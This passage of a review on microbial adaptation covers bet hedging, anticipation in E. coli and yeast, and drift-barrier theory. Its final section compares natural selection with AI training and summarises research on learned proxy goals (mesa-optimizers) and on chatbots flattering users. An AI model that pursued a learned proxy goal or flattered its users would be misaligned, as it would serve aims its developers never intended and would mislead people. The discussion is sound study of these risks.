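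But slow recovery would produce some of the same pattern without any hedging, since fewer slow cells would restart within the 24 hours of observation. The clear gap between the two groups makes this less likely to be the full explanation. The researchers also didn't measure how often the wild strains' ancestors met each sugar, so they couldn't check whether each strain had the right mixture for its history.

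In *Stochastic phenotypic switching arises in response to directional selection*, Baselga-Cervera, Medina-Chávez and colleagues (2025) found a similar split with a different origin in yeast that had evolved under selection for settling quickly in liquid, which favours large clusters of cells. After a day of growth, about half of the particles in these cultures had only one to a few cells each, but these made up less than 2 per cent of the total mass.

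The cause was the loss of a gene called ACE2, which normally helps daughter cells separate from their mothers. Deleting ACE2 in the ancestor made it produce both sizes too. Colonies grown from small clusters again contained both, so the small ones were not mutants that had regained the gene. Selection had favoured large size in every round, and the small clusters were a side effect of the mutation that made clusters large. The switch may not be entirely random, because large clusters release most of the small ones late in the growth cycle, perhaps when glucose runs out.

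The two studies are compatible because they concern different traits, and a side effect can later become useful. But the ACE2 strains show that two persistent types can appear in one genotype without any history of changing environments. The existence of two groups therefore does not by itself show a hedge in yeast lag. The case for one depends on the measured trade-off and on the link between lag and the share of recoverers.

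### Switching more when growth is slow

Ordinary random switching has a built-in drawback. A high rate helps badly adapted cells find a better state, but it also makes well-adapted cells leave a good one. de Groot, Tjalma and colleagues (2023), in *Effective bet-hedging through growth rate dependent stability*, calculated what happens if slow-growing cells switch more often than fast-growing ones. Suppose each environment lasts for a time *T*, one phenotype grows at rate 1 in it, and the *n* others don't grow. If the others switch *r* times as fast, the best long-run growth rate is about

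1 − 1/*T* − (1/*T*) ln(*Tn*/2) + (1/*T*) ln((1 + *r*)/2),

as long as *T* is about 10 or more and *r* is less than *nT*. With *T* = 10 and *n* = 100, this gives 0.28 for ordinary switching (*r* = 1), 0.45 for *r* = 10 and 0.67 for *r* = 100. The benefit comes from the badly adapted cells, which keep trying other phenotypes until they find one that grows.

The advantage doesn't depend on fine-tuning. De Groot and colleagues also simulated 1,875 random combinations of environments, growth rates and switching rates, and making the switching rate depend slightly on growth rate raised long-run growth in all but three. Cells might get this dependence without a dedicated circuit, because gene expression is generally noisier in slow-growing cells. If a switch requires a fluctuation of four standard deviations in a fast-growing cell, doubling the noise in a slow-growing cell reduces the requirement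 to two and makes the switch about 400 times as frequent. These figures come from calculations, and measurements of noise don't show that switching speeds up as much as the theory requires.

De Groot and colleagues don't regard this as sensing the environment, because a cell detects only that it is doing badly and still picks its next state at random. But Chatterjee and colleagues call switching responsive whenever its rate depends on the environment. This switching fits that definition, since the same phenotype is less stable where it grows slowly. Regulation and randomness also overlap in *E. coli* in that more heavily regulated genes tend to be noisier. De Groot and colleagues suggest that sensors may narrow the range of states worth trying, while noise lets the cell explore the states within that range.

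## Can microbes evolve to anticipate change?

A sensor usually detects a change only after it has begun, but some changes are preceded by a different signal. In anticipatory regulation, a cell responds to one signal by preparing for another condition that has usually followed that signal in the past. For example, the review *Evolutionary ecology meets the antibiotic crisis* reports that the cholera bacterium switches on genes for life in open water during the last phase of an infection, while still in the human gut.

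### What counts as anticipation

In a direct response, each condition switches on only the genes that help in that condition. Many stresses also switch on a shared set of protective genes, so a cell exposed to one stress survives another better. This cross-protection should work about equally well whichever stress comes first, whereas anticipation should help mainly when the conditions come in their usual order.

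Anticipation also differs from learning within one lifetime. A dog can learn that a bell means food, but a bacterium inherits the link between signal and response, which changes only through mutation and selection. *Probabilistic adaptation in changing microbial environments* (Katz and Springer, 2016) models something closer to learning, in which cells keep revising their estimate of how their surroundings fluctuate. Some cyanobacteria prepare for night using an internal daily rhythm, starting to make their nitrogen-fixing enzyme just before dark, according to *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals*.

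Amir Mitchell's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Environmental Conditioning* (2009), proposes three tests of whether selection favoured a link between an early condition and preparation for a later one. Exposure to the early condition should help cells in the later one, but not the reverse. Unrelated signals should not give the same help, and the preparation should be useless or harmful until the later condition arrives.

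### Warmth and low oxygen

When a mammal swallows *E. coli*, the bacterium warms up immediately and then runs short of oxygen in the gut. In *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008) tested whether warmth alone prepares it for low oxygen. They warmed cultures from 25 to 37 °C with plenty of oxygen and measured gene activity across the genome. The changes had a correlation of 0.39 with those that followed a loss of oxygen. The response to oxygen loss had almost no correlation with the response to ultraviolet light (−0.06) and little with the response to osmotic stress (0.11), so a general stress response is unlikely to explain the similarity. The warmed cells also turned down their genes for respiring with oxygen, although oxygen was still plentiful.

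The link also worked in reverse, with a loss of oxygen switching on heat-shock genes. This suggests that the bacterium doesn't only use warmth as a warning that oxygen will drop, but treats warmth and low oxygen as signs of the same place.

The researchers tested whether chemistry forces the two responses to occur together by letting a population evolve with the natural pattern reversed. Oxygen rose 40 minutes after each warming and fell 40 minutes after each cooling. Within 42 cycles, or fewer than 100 generations, the correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.19 at 16 minutes after warming, and from 0.39 to 0.06 at 44 minutes. Growth in the warm, oxygen-rich phase became more than 50 per cent faster.

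So the link isn't chemically necessary. But the result comes from a single population, and other mutations may have contributed to its faster growth. The experiment also can't show that life in the gut produced the link, and Tagkopoulos and colleagues accept that some other pattern in nature could have.

### Lactose before maltose

Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, looked for one-way links. In the gut, *E. coli* encounters lactose about three hours before another sugar, maltose. The thesis reports that lactose switched on the maltose genes about 37 per cent as strongly as maltose did, while maltose had no effect on the lactose genes.

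Mitchell then grew cells for three hours on glycerol, with or without lactose, and moved equal numbers to maltose. After about two hours, the cells that had been exposed to lactose outnumbered the others by 4 per cent. Some of this advantage could come from using lactose as food, since it was 1 per cent in a control where the cells moved to glycerol instead of maltose. Exposure to maltose gave cells no advantage when they moved to lactose, and exposure to galactose or sucrose gave them none when they moved to maltose.

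Three lines of *E. coli* evolved for 500 generations on plentiful lactose without maltose. In all three, lactose lost most of its effect on the maltose genes, though the bacteria still responded to maltose and grew on it. Earlier exposure to lactose no longer helped them grow on maltose.

Mitchell concludes that selection removed a response that had become only a burden. This is plausible, but the burden would have to be large. A mutant that starts as one cell in a million must grow about 4 per cent faster than the original cells to become as common as them within 500 generations, which is a lot to gain from switching off a few partly active genes. The mutations may have had other benefits on lactose. Lines evolved on a different sugar, or on lactose followed by maltose, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

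### The stresses of wine-making

Yeast in fermenting grape juice is first exposed to heat and rising ethanol. When the sugar runs out, the yeast switches to respiration, which produces damaging forms of oxygen. Mitchell exposed yeast to a mild stress and then to a severe one that normally kills 99.5 per cent of cells. The table shows how many times more cells survived the severe stress with the mild stress beforehand than without it.

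| Mild stress first | Then severe heat | Then severe ethanol | Then severe oxidative stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 31 | 4.0 | 46 |
| Ethanol | 3.1 | 5.3 | 29 |
| Oxidative stress | 1.5 | Less than 0.1 | 18 |

Survival rose 46-fold, from 0.5 per cent of cells to about 23 per cent. Heat protected yeast from oxidative stress even better than mild oxidative stress did, but oxidative stress gave little protection from heat and made ethanol far more deadly. Osmotic stress, which doesn't normally come just before the switch to respiration, gave almost no protection from oxidative stress. The evidence for the other pair, heat and ethanol, is weak because each protected against the other about equally.

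Mitchell also tested 29 mutants, each lacking a gene that both heat and oxidative stress switch on. About 65 per cent were more sensitive than normal yeast to oxidative stress, and none was significantly more sensitive to heat. This suggests that heated yeast switches on these genes to prepare for oxidative stress. However, the heat was mild enough for 90 per cent of normal cells to survive, so the test could have missed small benefits of the genes during heat. Mitchell suggested letting yeast evolve with heat but no oxidative stress afterwards, to test whether the response disappears when it is no longer useful.

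### When does it pay to prepare early?

Whether preparation pays depends on how often the signal is right, how long the wait is, what preparing costs and what it saves. Let *p* be the probability that the later condition follows the signal and *W* the wait. *B*(*W*) is the growth that prepared cells gain when the condition arrives, and *C*(*W*) is the growth they lose by making proteins early. After a false alarm, they keep making the proteins for a time *L*. Mitchell's condition for anticipation is then

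*p*[*B*(*W*) − *C*(*W*)] > (1 − *p*)*C*(*L*).

In the model, the cost grows in proportion to time, so *C*(*W*) = *cW*. The benefit levels off, because a protein's amount stops rising once growth dilutes it as fast as the cell makes it. If *b* is the extra growth rate from a full supply and *g* the cell's normal growth rate,

*B*(*W*) = *b*(1 − e^(−*gW*))/*g*,

provided that the later condition lasts long enough for unprepared cells to catch up.

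Suppose cells double every hour (*g* = 0.69), a full supply of the proteins adds 0.10 per hour to the growth rate in the later condition, and making them early subtracts 0.02 per hour. The table gives the benefit, *B*, and the loss, *C*, as changes in the logarithm of population size. If a false alarm lasts as long as the usual wait, the condition on *p* reduces to *p* > *C*/*B*.

| Wait | Benefit if the condition comes | Cost of preparing | Preparing pays if the signal is right more than |
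|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0.042 | 0.01 | 24 per cent of the time |
| 1 hour | 0.072 | 0.02 | 28 per cent |
| 3 hours | 0.126 | 0.06 | 48 per cent |
| 6 hours | 0.142 | 0.12 | 84 per cent |
| 8 hours | 0.144 | 0.16 | Never pays |

With a three-hour wait and a signal that is right 80 per cent of the time, the average gain is 0.8 × 0.126 − 0.06 = 0.041. The population ends up about 4 per cent larger each time it meets the signal, and 100 signals would give it a 60-fold advantage. If the signal is right only 40 per cent of the time, preparing loses about 1 per cent per signal. An eight-hour warning is too early even if it is always right, so a cell would do better to wait for a later cue.

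Some cues are reliable almost by necessity. *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff* points out that when cells use up a mixture of foods at unequal rates, a falling level of the preferred food always signals that it will run out. Yeast can use this cue to prepare for the next food.

Mitchell's model also predicts that *E. coli* should prepare only partly for maltose, which matches what it does. But this prediction depends on Dekel and Alon's bent cost curve for the Lac proteins, which later measurements called into question. If the cost and benefit curves are both straight lines, a cell should prepare fully or not at all. Nobody had measured the costs and benefits for maltose in the gut, so the agreement is only a rough test.

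### Evolving a new link

Mitchell also tried to evolve a new anticipatory response in *E. coli* by giving the bacteria maltose every day, followed by either lactose or a heat shock, for 113 cycles. The bacteria did not evolve to use maltose as a signal of what came next. Those that received heat shocks became more resistant to heat whether or not they had been exposed to maltose first, which made a warning less useful.

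*Adaptive Prediction Emerges Over Short Evolutionary Time Scales* (2017) reports an experiment that exposed yeast to caffeine, a neutral signal, and then to a non-lethal dose of the toxin 5-FOA. In between, the cells had to make their own uracil, a building block of RNA, which weeded out mutants that had become permanently resistant to the toxin. Within 50 to 150 generations, the yeast had evolved to prepare for the toxin when exposed to caffeine.

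Mahilkar, Venkataraman and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Evolution of Anticipatory Regulation in Escherichia coli*, first used a model to choose their conditions. The model predicted that anticipation is most likely to evolve when preparation brings a large benefit and the protective protein lasts for an intermediate time. If the protein breaks down quickly, the cell must keep replacing it while waiting. If it lasts very long, the early signal alone is enough to control all the switching.

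They therefore alternated the sugar rhamnose with paraquat, a poison that causes oxidative stress, every 12 hours for about 850 generations. They then tested whether growing in rhamnose first made cells grow faster in paraquat. It made no difference at 300 generations, helped two of the three lines at 600, and helped all three by 850. Three control lines exposed only to rhamnose and three exposed only to paraquat showed no such benefit.

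The growth evidence is weaker than this pattern suggests, because Mahilkar and colleagues counted some differences as significant at *p*-values of up to 0.15. Gene activity gives firmer support. In all three alternating lines, but not in the ancestor or the controls, rhamnose switched on *soxS*, a gene that controls the defence against oxidative stress. The mechanism is unknown, since none of the lines had mutations in the regulators of rhamnose use or of *soxS*, although some had mutations in genes that affect many other genes.

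These experiments show that a new link can evolve within a few hundred generations, but not that such links are common in nature. *Indirect and suboptimal control of gene expression is widespread in bacteria* searched for them in the bacterium *Shewanella oneidensis*, using 203 pairs of growth conditions, and found only two statistically significant candidates. In the stronger one, bacteria growing on amino acids switched on genes that they need on gelatin but not on amino acids, including some for taking up peptides (short protein fragments). They may do this only because they can't tell amino acids from the peptides in gelatin. The search doesn't rule out anticipation in the wild, because two laboratory media may not follow each other in the bacterium's natural habitat.

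### What prediction adds to feedback

Bernhardt, O'Connor and colleagues note in *Life in fluctuating environments* that feedback always lags, because it acts only after a cell's internal state has changed. If a house's radiators take half an hour to warm up, a thermostat can't prevent the room from cooling during the first half hour of a cold spell, but a weather forecast allows the heating to be turned on early. The causal controllers in the glycolysis model faced a similar delay, since they could react only to present and past ATP levels. A cue is also a present measurement, but it carries information about a disturbance that hasn't arrived yet. Advance warning is especially valuable to a cell whose food is about to run out, because afterwards it can hardly make the proteins it needs.

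How much a cue helps depends on its correlation with the later disturbance. If both have a variance of 1 and their correlation is *r*, the best linear response subtracts *r* times the cue from the disturbance and leaves a variance of 1 − *r*². With *r* = 0.9, the response removes 81 per cent of the variance.

Suppose the correlation then changes to *r*′ while the cells keep their old response. The remaining variance becomes

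1 − 2*rr*′ + *r*².

If the correlation disappears (*r*′ = 0), this is 1.81, which is 81 per cent worse than not responding to the cue at all. The old response does harm whenever *r*′ falls below *r*/2. Feedback would still correct some of the error, but a cell can't detect from the cue alone that the cue has stopped being useful. In the reversed environment, *E. coli*'s response to warmth reduced respiration just before oxygen arrived.

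### A hedge across conditions, tuned to one habitat

Anticipation fits the definition of a hedged design because cells give up some growth under the first condition to do better under the next. But the response is also tuned to how often the second condition follows the first, so it can be optimal in only one habitat.

The model by Omer and colleagues, in which the present food serves as the cue for the next, shows what this tuning is worth. The part of the average lag that depends on how cells divide their protein reserve is

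−τ Σ *w* ln *q*,

where *w* is the probability of each possible next food, *q* the share of the reserve for it, and τ the time scale of adjustment. With τ at one hour, the table compares an even split between two foods with a reserve divided 70 to 30.

| Chances of the two foods coming next | Reserve split evenly | Reserve split 70 to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 70 and 30 per cent | 42 minutes | 37 minutes |
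| 30 and 70 per cent | 42 minutes | 57 minutes |

Compared with an even split, the tuned population saves the five minutes per change calculated earlier in its usual habitat, but loses 15 in a habitat where the odds are reversed. If it could not tell the two habitats apart, tuning would be better than the even split only if the usual habitat accounted for more than about three quarters of all changes.

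Microbes can also evolve to match a regular schedule without any cue, as simulated populations did with food deliveries in *Trusting the hand that feeds*. Such a population could suffer if the next delivery came late.

It is also unclear how *E. coli* hedges in its partial response to lactose, because Mitchell measured whole cultures. Every cell may switch on its maltose genes a little, or some cells may switch them on fully while others don't respond. The second pattern could be bet hedging that starts only when lactose appears. Measuring single cells could distinguish the two patterns.

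## How finely can selection tune a trait?

*E. coli* could produce several per cent more cells with every change of food by matching a protein reserve to one habitat, but many adjustments to a regulatory circuit would help far less. Chance also affects which cells leave descendants, and it outweighs advantages below a threshold that depends on population size.

### Chance in a finite population

Suppose half the cells in a population of constant size *N* carry a mutation that doesn't affect fitness. Some cells happen to leave more descendants than others, so the mutation's share changes randomly each generation, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√*N*). That is 0.5 percentage points in a population of 10,000 and 0.005 in one of 100 million. Over about *N* generations, these random changes, called genetic drift, typically shift the mutation's share by 50 percentage points, which is enough for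 it to disappear or take over.

If the mutation raises fitness by a small fraction *s*, selection also increases its share by about *s*/4 per generation. Over *N* generations that adds up to roughly *Ns*/4, so selection outweighs drift only if *s* is larger than about 1/*N*.

Biologists call a mutation fixed once every member of the population carries it. For a mutation that starts in one cell, the standard formula for the probability of fixation is

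*P* = (1 − e^(−2*s*))/(1 − e^(−2*Ns*)).

In a population of size *N*, a neutral mutation has a probability of 1/*N* of spreading to every member. If a mutation raises fitness by a fraction *s* that is small but well above 1/*N*, the probability is about 2*s*, so even a mutation that raises fitness by 1 per cent is lost about 98 times in 100. The table compares helpful and harmful mutations with a neutral one.

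| Size of the fitness effect | Fixation if helpful (neutral = 1) | Fixation if harmful (neutral = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1/*N* | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 1/*N* | 2.3 | 0.3 |
| 5/*N* | 10 | 0.0005 |
| 100/*N* | 200 | Practically 0 |

A helpful mutation is only slightly more likely to become fixed than an equally harmful one in the first row, but about 20,000 times as likely in the third.

Real populations grow and shrink, so biologists replace *N* with the effective population size, *N*ₑ, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. A population that has 1,000 members every tenth generation and 1 million in the others has an *N*ₑ of only about 10,000, because most of the drift happens while it is small. Li, Baehr and colleagues write in *A Narrow Range of Transcript-error Rates Across the Tree of Life* (2023) that no known species has an *N*ₑ above 1 billion. If so, selection cannot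 reliably favour an advantage much smaller than one part in a billion in any known species.

### How exact could lac expression be?

On Dekel and Alon's fitted curve for the lac operon at 0.5 mM lactose, a protein level that is a small fraction δ away from the optimum lowers growth by about 0.1δ². A 10 per cent error therefore lowers growth by 0.1 per cent, and a 1 per cent error lowers it by only 0.001 per cent.

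Setting 0.1δ² equal to 1/*N*ₑ gives δ = √(10/*N*ₑ). Drift outweighs selection once the error is below roughly 0.03 per cent in a population of 100 million, or roughly 3 per cent in a population of 10,000. Selection is only 100 times more precise in the larger population, which is 10,000 times the size, because the loss of fitness is proportional to the square of the error.

Real populations are unlikely to reach this floor. Near the threshold, a mutation takes about 2*N*ₑ generations to become fixed. A population of 100 million cells, dividing at the pace of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment, would need roughly 80,000 years. The best level would have to stay the same throughout, but a 1 per cent change in lactose moves it by about 0.2 per cent, six times the smallest error that selection could in theory correct.

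The right mutations also have to exist. If every available mutation changes expression by at least 5 per cent, a cell that makes 2 per cent too much can't improve, since the smallest reduction would leave it with 3 per cent too little. Mutations may also push expression mostly in one direction. In *Drift barriers and evolvability*, Masel places the limit of tuning where selection becomes as weak as this mutation bias.

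Small improvements also have to compete with large ones elsewhere in the genome. Venkataram, Monasky and colleagues followed *E. coli* populations whose protein-making machinery worked poorly (*Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection*, 2020). Selection first improved the machinery, then shifted to other parts of the cell before the machinery had fully recovered. Mutations that would have improved it further were still possible, but more beneficial mutations elsewhere spread first. A mutant with an advantage of one part in 100 million has little chance of spreading in a flask where hundreds of better mutants arise every day.

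### The drift barrier

The biologist Michael Lynch has argued that genetic drift limits how finely selection can tune many cellular traits, which is called the drift-barrier hypothesis. *Genetic drift, selection and the evolution of the mutation rate* (Lynch, Ackerman and colleagues, 2016) applies the hypothesis to the accuracy of DNA copying, one of the few cellular traits that biologists can measure across all forms of life.

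Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection favours accurate copying. As the mutation rate falls, each further improvement in accuracy prevents fewer mutations and so adds less to fitness. Mutations also probably damage the genes for copying and repairing DNA more often than they improve them. The rate should stop falling when the next improvement would raise fitness by less than about 1/*N*ₑ (or 1/(2*N*ₑ) in organisms with two copies of each gene).

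The hypothesis therefore predicts higher mutation rates in species with smaller populations. The rates below come from *Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate*, by Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues, except the one for *E. coli*. The *E. coli* rate is the one mutation per 1,000 generations mentioned earlier, divided by the 4.6 million bases in the genome.

| Species | Mutations per DNA base per generation |
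|---|---|
| Human | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small plant | 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii*, a single-celled alga | 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| *E. coli* | About 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| *Tetrahymena thermophila*, a single-celled ciliate | 7.6 × 10⁻¹² |

Biologists usually estimate *N*ₑ at about 10,000 for humans and about 100 million for *E. coli*, whose mutation rate is about 60 times lower. Way Sung and colleagues added a second factor, the amount of coding DNA, in *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* (2012). A species with more coding DNA has more places where a mutation can do harm, so selection should push its mutation rate per base lower. This could explain why some single-celled eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), which have both large populations and large genomes, have lower rates than bacteria.

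Yeasts provide a more specific test. Selection should act most effectively on DNA repair in the state in which an organism usually lives. Budding yeast mostly has two copies of each chromosome, and Lafond and colleagues report that its mutation rate is lower with two copies than with one. Fission yeast mostly has one copy, and in a 2026 experiment its mutation rate was lower with one copy than with two. A simple correlation between population size and some other trait would not have predicted this reversal.

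Li and colleagues go further and state that no one has found a cellular feature that selection has pushed to its physical limit. That may be too strong, since *E. coli*'s chemotaxis receptors seem to use close to the least energy possible to record a new attractant level. But if Lynch is right, a trait can stay well short of its physical limit because the remaining improvements are too small for selection to favour.

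### Objections from mutation rates

The main correlation, between mutation rate and *N*ₑ, is partly built into the method, because researchers often calculate *N*ₑ from genetic diversity and the mutation rate. *Elevated rates and biased spectra of mutations*, for example, uses *N*ₑ = π/2μ, where π is the share of DNA bases that differ between two members of a species and μ is the mutation rate. If the measured μ is twice the true value, the calculated *N*ₑ is half what it should be. Errors in μ therefore create a negative correlation even if population size has no effect on the mutation rate.

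Such errors are unlikely to account for a thousandfold range of mutation rates, but independent evidence of population size would help. The same study found some in lactic acid bacteria. *Lactobacillus acidophilus* had a calculated *N*ₑ of about 35,000, compared with at least 10 million for two other species. It also had a smaller genome and fewer genes than the other two, which often happens when selection on a bacterium is weak.

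Population size also correlates with other traits, especially lifespan. A comparison of 55 vertebrates found that mutation rates fall as *N*ₑ rises, even after controlling for shared ancestry. But when Weinstein and Roy (2026) accounted for several life-history traits, generation time affected both *N*ₑ and the mutation rate, while *N*ₑ had no separate effect. Lafond and colleagues treat this result as a serious challenge and call for evolution experiments.

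Part of the answer may be that selection and drift grow stronger together. De Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues (2026), in *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, show that almost all measured animals have between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ mutations per base per generation, although their generation times differ a thousandfold. Suppose a faulty repair gene adds a fixed number of mutations every year. In a species that reproduces at age 25, it adds 25 times as many per generation as in a species that reproduces at age one, so selection against it is stronger. If the long-lived species has an *N*ₑ 25 times smaller, drift is stronger too, and the two effects cancel out. *Population size interacts with reproductive longevity to shape the germline mutation rate* makes a similar argument from data published in 2025.

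This keeps the hypothesis viable for animals but makes it harder to test, because it is now consistent with either a clear correlation or none. It does fit the finding in *Evolution of the highest fidelity DNA replication systems* (2026) that humans have one of the highest mutation rates per generation but one of the lowest per division of the cells that lead to eggs and sperm. Selection depends on how many mutations a child inherits, and those cells divide many times before producing an egg or sperm.

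Bacteria raise a different problem, because selection should have pushed their mutation rate lower than it is. In a population that never exchanges genes, a mutation that improves DNA copying stays linked to every benefit it brings. By the formula in Lafond and colleagues' review, its advantage equals the number of harmful mutations it prevents per generation. If a tenth of *E. coli*'s mutations are harmful, each cell acquires 0.0001 harmful mutations per generation. Preventing 1 per cent of them would give an advantage of one in a million, which is 100 times the threshold for a population of 100 million.

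Gene exchange could explain some of this gap, because it separates the improved copying gene from the undamaged genes it has protected. In Lafond and colleagues' simulations, where each harmful mutation lowered fitness by 7 per cent, populations without sex fixed such improvements 6.4 times as often as fully sexual ones. Milder mutations would make the difference larger. But *E. coli* exchanges genes only occasionally, so gene exchange may not be enough to explain the gap.

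Accuracy may also have its own disadvantages. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* argues that selection actively maintains the mutation rate, and includes the time and energy that proofreading takes among the forces involved. Deleting a single yeast gene, *PSP2*, lowers the mutation rate by 42 per cent. Mutations that disable a gene are common, so if a lower rate were always better, yeast should have lost *PSP2* long ago. The gene also helps cells recycle their own parts, which may be why yeast has kept it.

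*Antimutator and Mutational Spectrum Effects Can Combine to Reduce Evolutionary Potential* reports a similar case in *E. coli*, where deleting the gene *nudJ* lowers the mutation rate but also lowers the density that the bacteria can reach. The study notes that a mutation's effect on the rate can differ between the laboratory and the wild, so finding one that lowers the rate in the laboratory doesn't refute the drift barrier. Lafond and colleagues add that the only well-supported examples of a direct disadvantage of accuracy come from RNA viruses. The comparison across distant species still favours a role for drift, but the yeast and *E. coli* mutants make it doubtful that drift alone stops the rate from falling.

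### Errors in RNA

If drift sets the limits for cellular traits, other kinds of error should also depend on population size. Li and colleagues tested this by measuring how often cells make mistakes when copying DNA into RNA. The error rates lay between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ per base in bacteria, yeast, plants and animals, and the highest was only about five times the lowest. A model based on population size and cell biology explained about 20 per cent of the differences. The simplest version predicted that a tenfold increase in its combined measure of selection would reduce errors tenfold, but the observed reduction was only about 13 per cent. This relationship was not statistically significant when one unusual bacterium was excluded.

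A balance between accuracy and speed doesn't explain the narrow range well either. Cell-division times differ about 50-fold among the species, but slow-growing species don't copy more accurately. Li and colleagues conclude that their theory is missing an important factor.

Drift better explains why cells don't control accuracy gene by gene. An average site in an RNA molecule is wrong about seven times in a million. If the same change in the DNA would lower fitness by 0.1 per cent, a mutation that prevented every error at that site would raise fitness by at most 7 parts in a billion, and probably less because correct copies make up for faulty ones. As we would then expect, the researchers found no consistent tendency for heavily used genes to have fewer errors.

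### Safeguards that relax selection on one another

In *Drift, Mutation Pressure, and the Origins of Complex Cellular Features*, Lynch (2012) argues that adding a second safeguard would get a cell past the drift barrier only temporarily. He calls this process evolutionary layering.

Suppose one protein in 1,000 misfolds, and drift keeps selection from lowering that figure. A chaperone then evolves that rescues nine out of ten misfolded proteins, leaving one in 10,000 misfolded. A mutation that makes misfolding 10 per cent more common now does a tenth of the harm it did before, too little for selection to remove the mutation. Mutations that slightly weaken the chaperone can spread too. Folding and the chaperone both get worse until one protein in 1,000 is again left misfolded. By then, perhaps one in 200 misfolds and the chaperone rescues only four out of five of those.

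In Lynch's model, errors fall quickly when the second safeguard appears, then return to their old level within about 100 million generations. The cell now has more parts, performs no better, and is more sensitive to mutations that disable either safeguard. Selection acts only on the combined error, so one safeguard can improve while the other decays, and a population may lose one of them.

Lynch's evidence that a safeguard relaxes selection comes mainly from GroEL, a chaperone that encloses proteins while they fold. When researchers evolved enzymes in *E. coli* with extra GroEL, the enzymes accumulated twice as many amino-acid changes as they did in controls. Genes for proteins that depend on GroEL also have fewer of the codons that ribosomes read most accurately. In *Buchnera*, a bacterium with small populations that lives inside aphids, GroEL makes up about 10 per cent of all protein, possibly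 to compensate for mutations that have accumulated through drift.

*Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* provides experimental support from DNA repair. Populations that lacked mismatch repair, which corrects copying errors, evolved lower mutation rates through other mechanisms. This suggests that those mechanisms had room to improve, as expected if mismatch repair had relaxed selection on them. The experiment shows that one safeguard can make up for the lack of another, but it does not show that mismatch repair brought no lasting gain when it first evolved.

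### Complexity without a benefit

Some complexity may never have been useful. Suppose protein B happens to stick to protein A and hold it in shape. Mutations that would once have ruined A now do no harm, so they accumulate until A can't work without B. The cell then needs two proteins for a job that one used to do, and it can't easily go back to using one.

Lynch describes a case like this in fungi. In most eukaryotes, part of an enzyme that pumps acid is a ring made of five copies of one protein and one copy of another. In fungi, the gene for the first protein was duplicated, and each copy then lost part of its ability to bind its neighbours, so the ring now needs three kinds of protein. Researchers reconstructed the ancestral protein and found that it could replace both descendants. There is no evidence that the new ring works better or does anything new. Similarly, Li and colleagues point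 out that the enzymes that copy DNA into RNA have nearly twice as many parts in eukaryotes as in bacteria but are no more accurate.

Lynch concludes that there is no evidence at any level that selection favours complexity. The experiments on anticipation make this hard to accept for regulation, because *E. coli* evolved a new regulatory link only where the link was useful. The claim that small populations accumulate larger and more complex genomes also has problems. Whitney (2011) defends a reanalysis that allowed for shared ancestry and found little support for the claim. *Mammals with Small Populations Do Not Exhibit Larger Genomes* (Roddy, Alvarez-Ponce and Roy, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion for mammals, though it uses estimates of actual population size, which can differ greatly from *N*ₑ.

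### Telling layering from robustness

Control engineers usually explain layers by what they do for the cell. Doyle (2012), for example, describes them as a way to handle trade-offs between fast control that uses many resources and slow control that uses few. Under both explanations, a new safeguard can spread because it helps at first, but they differ on whether the benefit lasts.

Removing a safeguard can't settle this, because the cell will do worse on either account. Under layering, it will do worse because the other parts have come to depend on the safeguard. The table lists observations that would be more informative.

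| Observation | Layering predicts | Lasting robustness predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Species with and without the safeguard, with similar *N*ₑ | Equal performance | Better performance with it |
| Older safeguards after a new one spreads | They become less accurate | They stay as accurate |
| Populations that lose a safeguard and evolve for a long time | They recover through the others | They stay worse under the disturbance it corrected |
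| Where safeguards are most common | Small populations | Variable environments |

The small-population prediction resembles Masel's view that small populations accumulate faults and then evolve a second line of defence against them. *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection* shows that *N*ₑ alone can make the average trait differ between populations under identical selection, but it warns that differences in selection between species can hide this effect.

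Layering should weaken selection most when two safeguards correct the same error. The heat-shock loops in *E. coli* mostly do different jobs, so selection on each should be stronger than on two copies of the same safeguard. But *Proteus mirabilis* manages without regulated degradation, so the degradation loop in *E. coli* may still bring no lasting advantage. Comparing how well the two species survive heat, and how much growth each gives up to do so, would be a better test than deleting the loop from *E. coli*.

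## How far does natural selection resemble the training of AI systems?

Most AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable values called weights. Developers train a network by gradient descent. They run it on a batch of examples, calculate a loss (a score for how wrong its outputs were), and work out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the loss. They then adjust every weight a little in the better direction and repeat. Like natural selection, this improves a design in small steps without a plan, so AI researchers often use evolution to predict what training will produce.

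### Predictions drawn from evolution

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* when training might produce a network that itself searches for good actions, which they call a mesa-optimizer. Their biological example is the human brain, because evolution selected our ancestors for passing on genes but produced brains with goals of their own, and some people choose not to have children. A network might similarly learn a goal that only happened to earn a high score in training. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to go to doors or to go to red things, and the two look the same until it meets a blue door. Hubinger and colleagues call evolution "an evocative analogy" and don't expect it to survive close scrutiny.

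Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely more heavily on the comparison between evolution and training in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its online supplement *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* gives the example of a liking for sugar, which led our ancestors to nutritious food but now leads people to junk food. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AI systems similar stand-ins for what developers want, and think that chatbots that flatter their users already show this. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, instead applies evolution to the competition among finished AI systems to be used and copied.

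### One step of selection and one step of training

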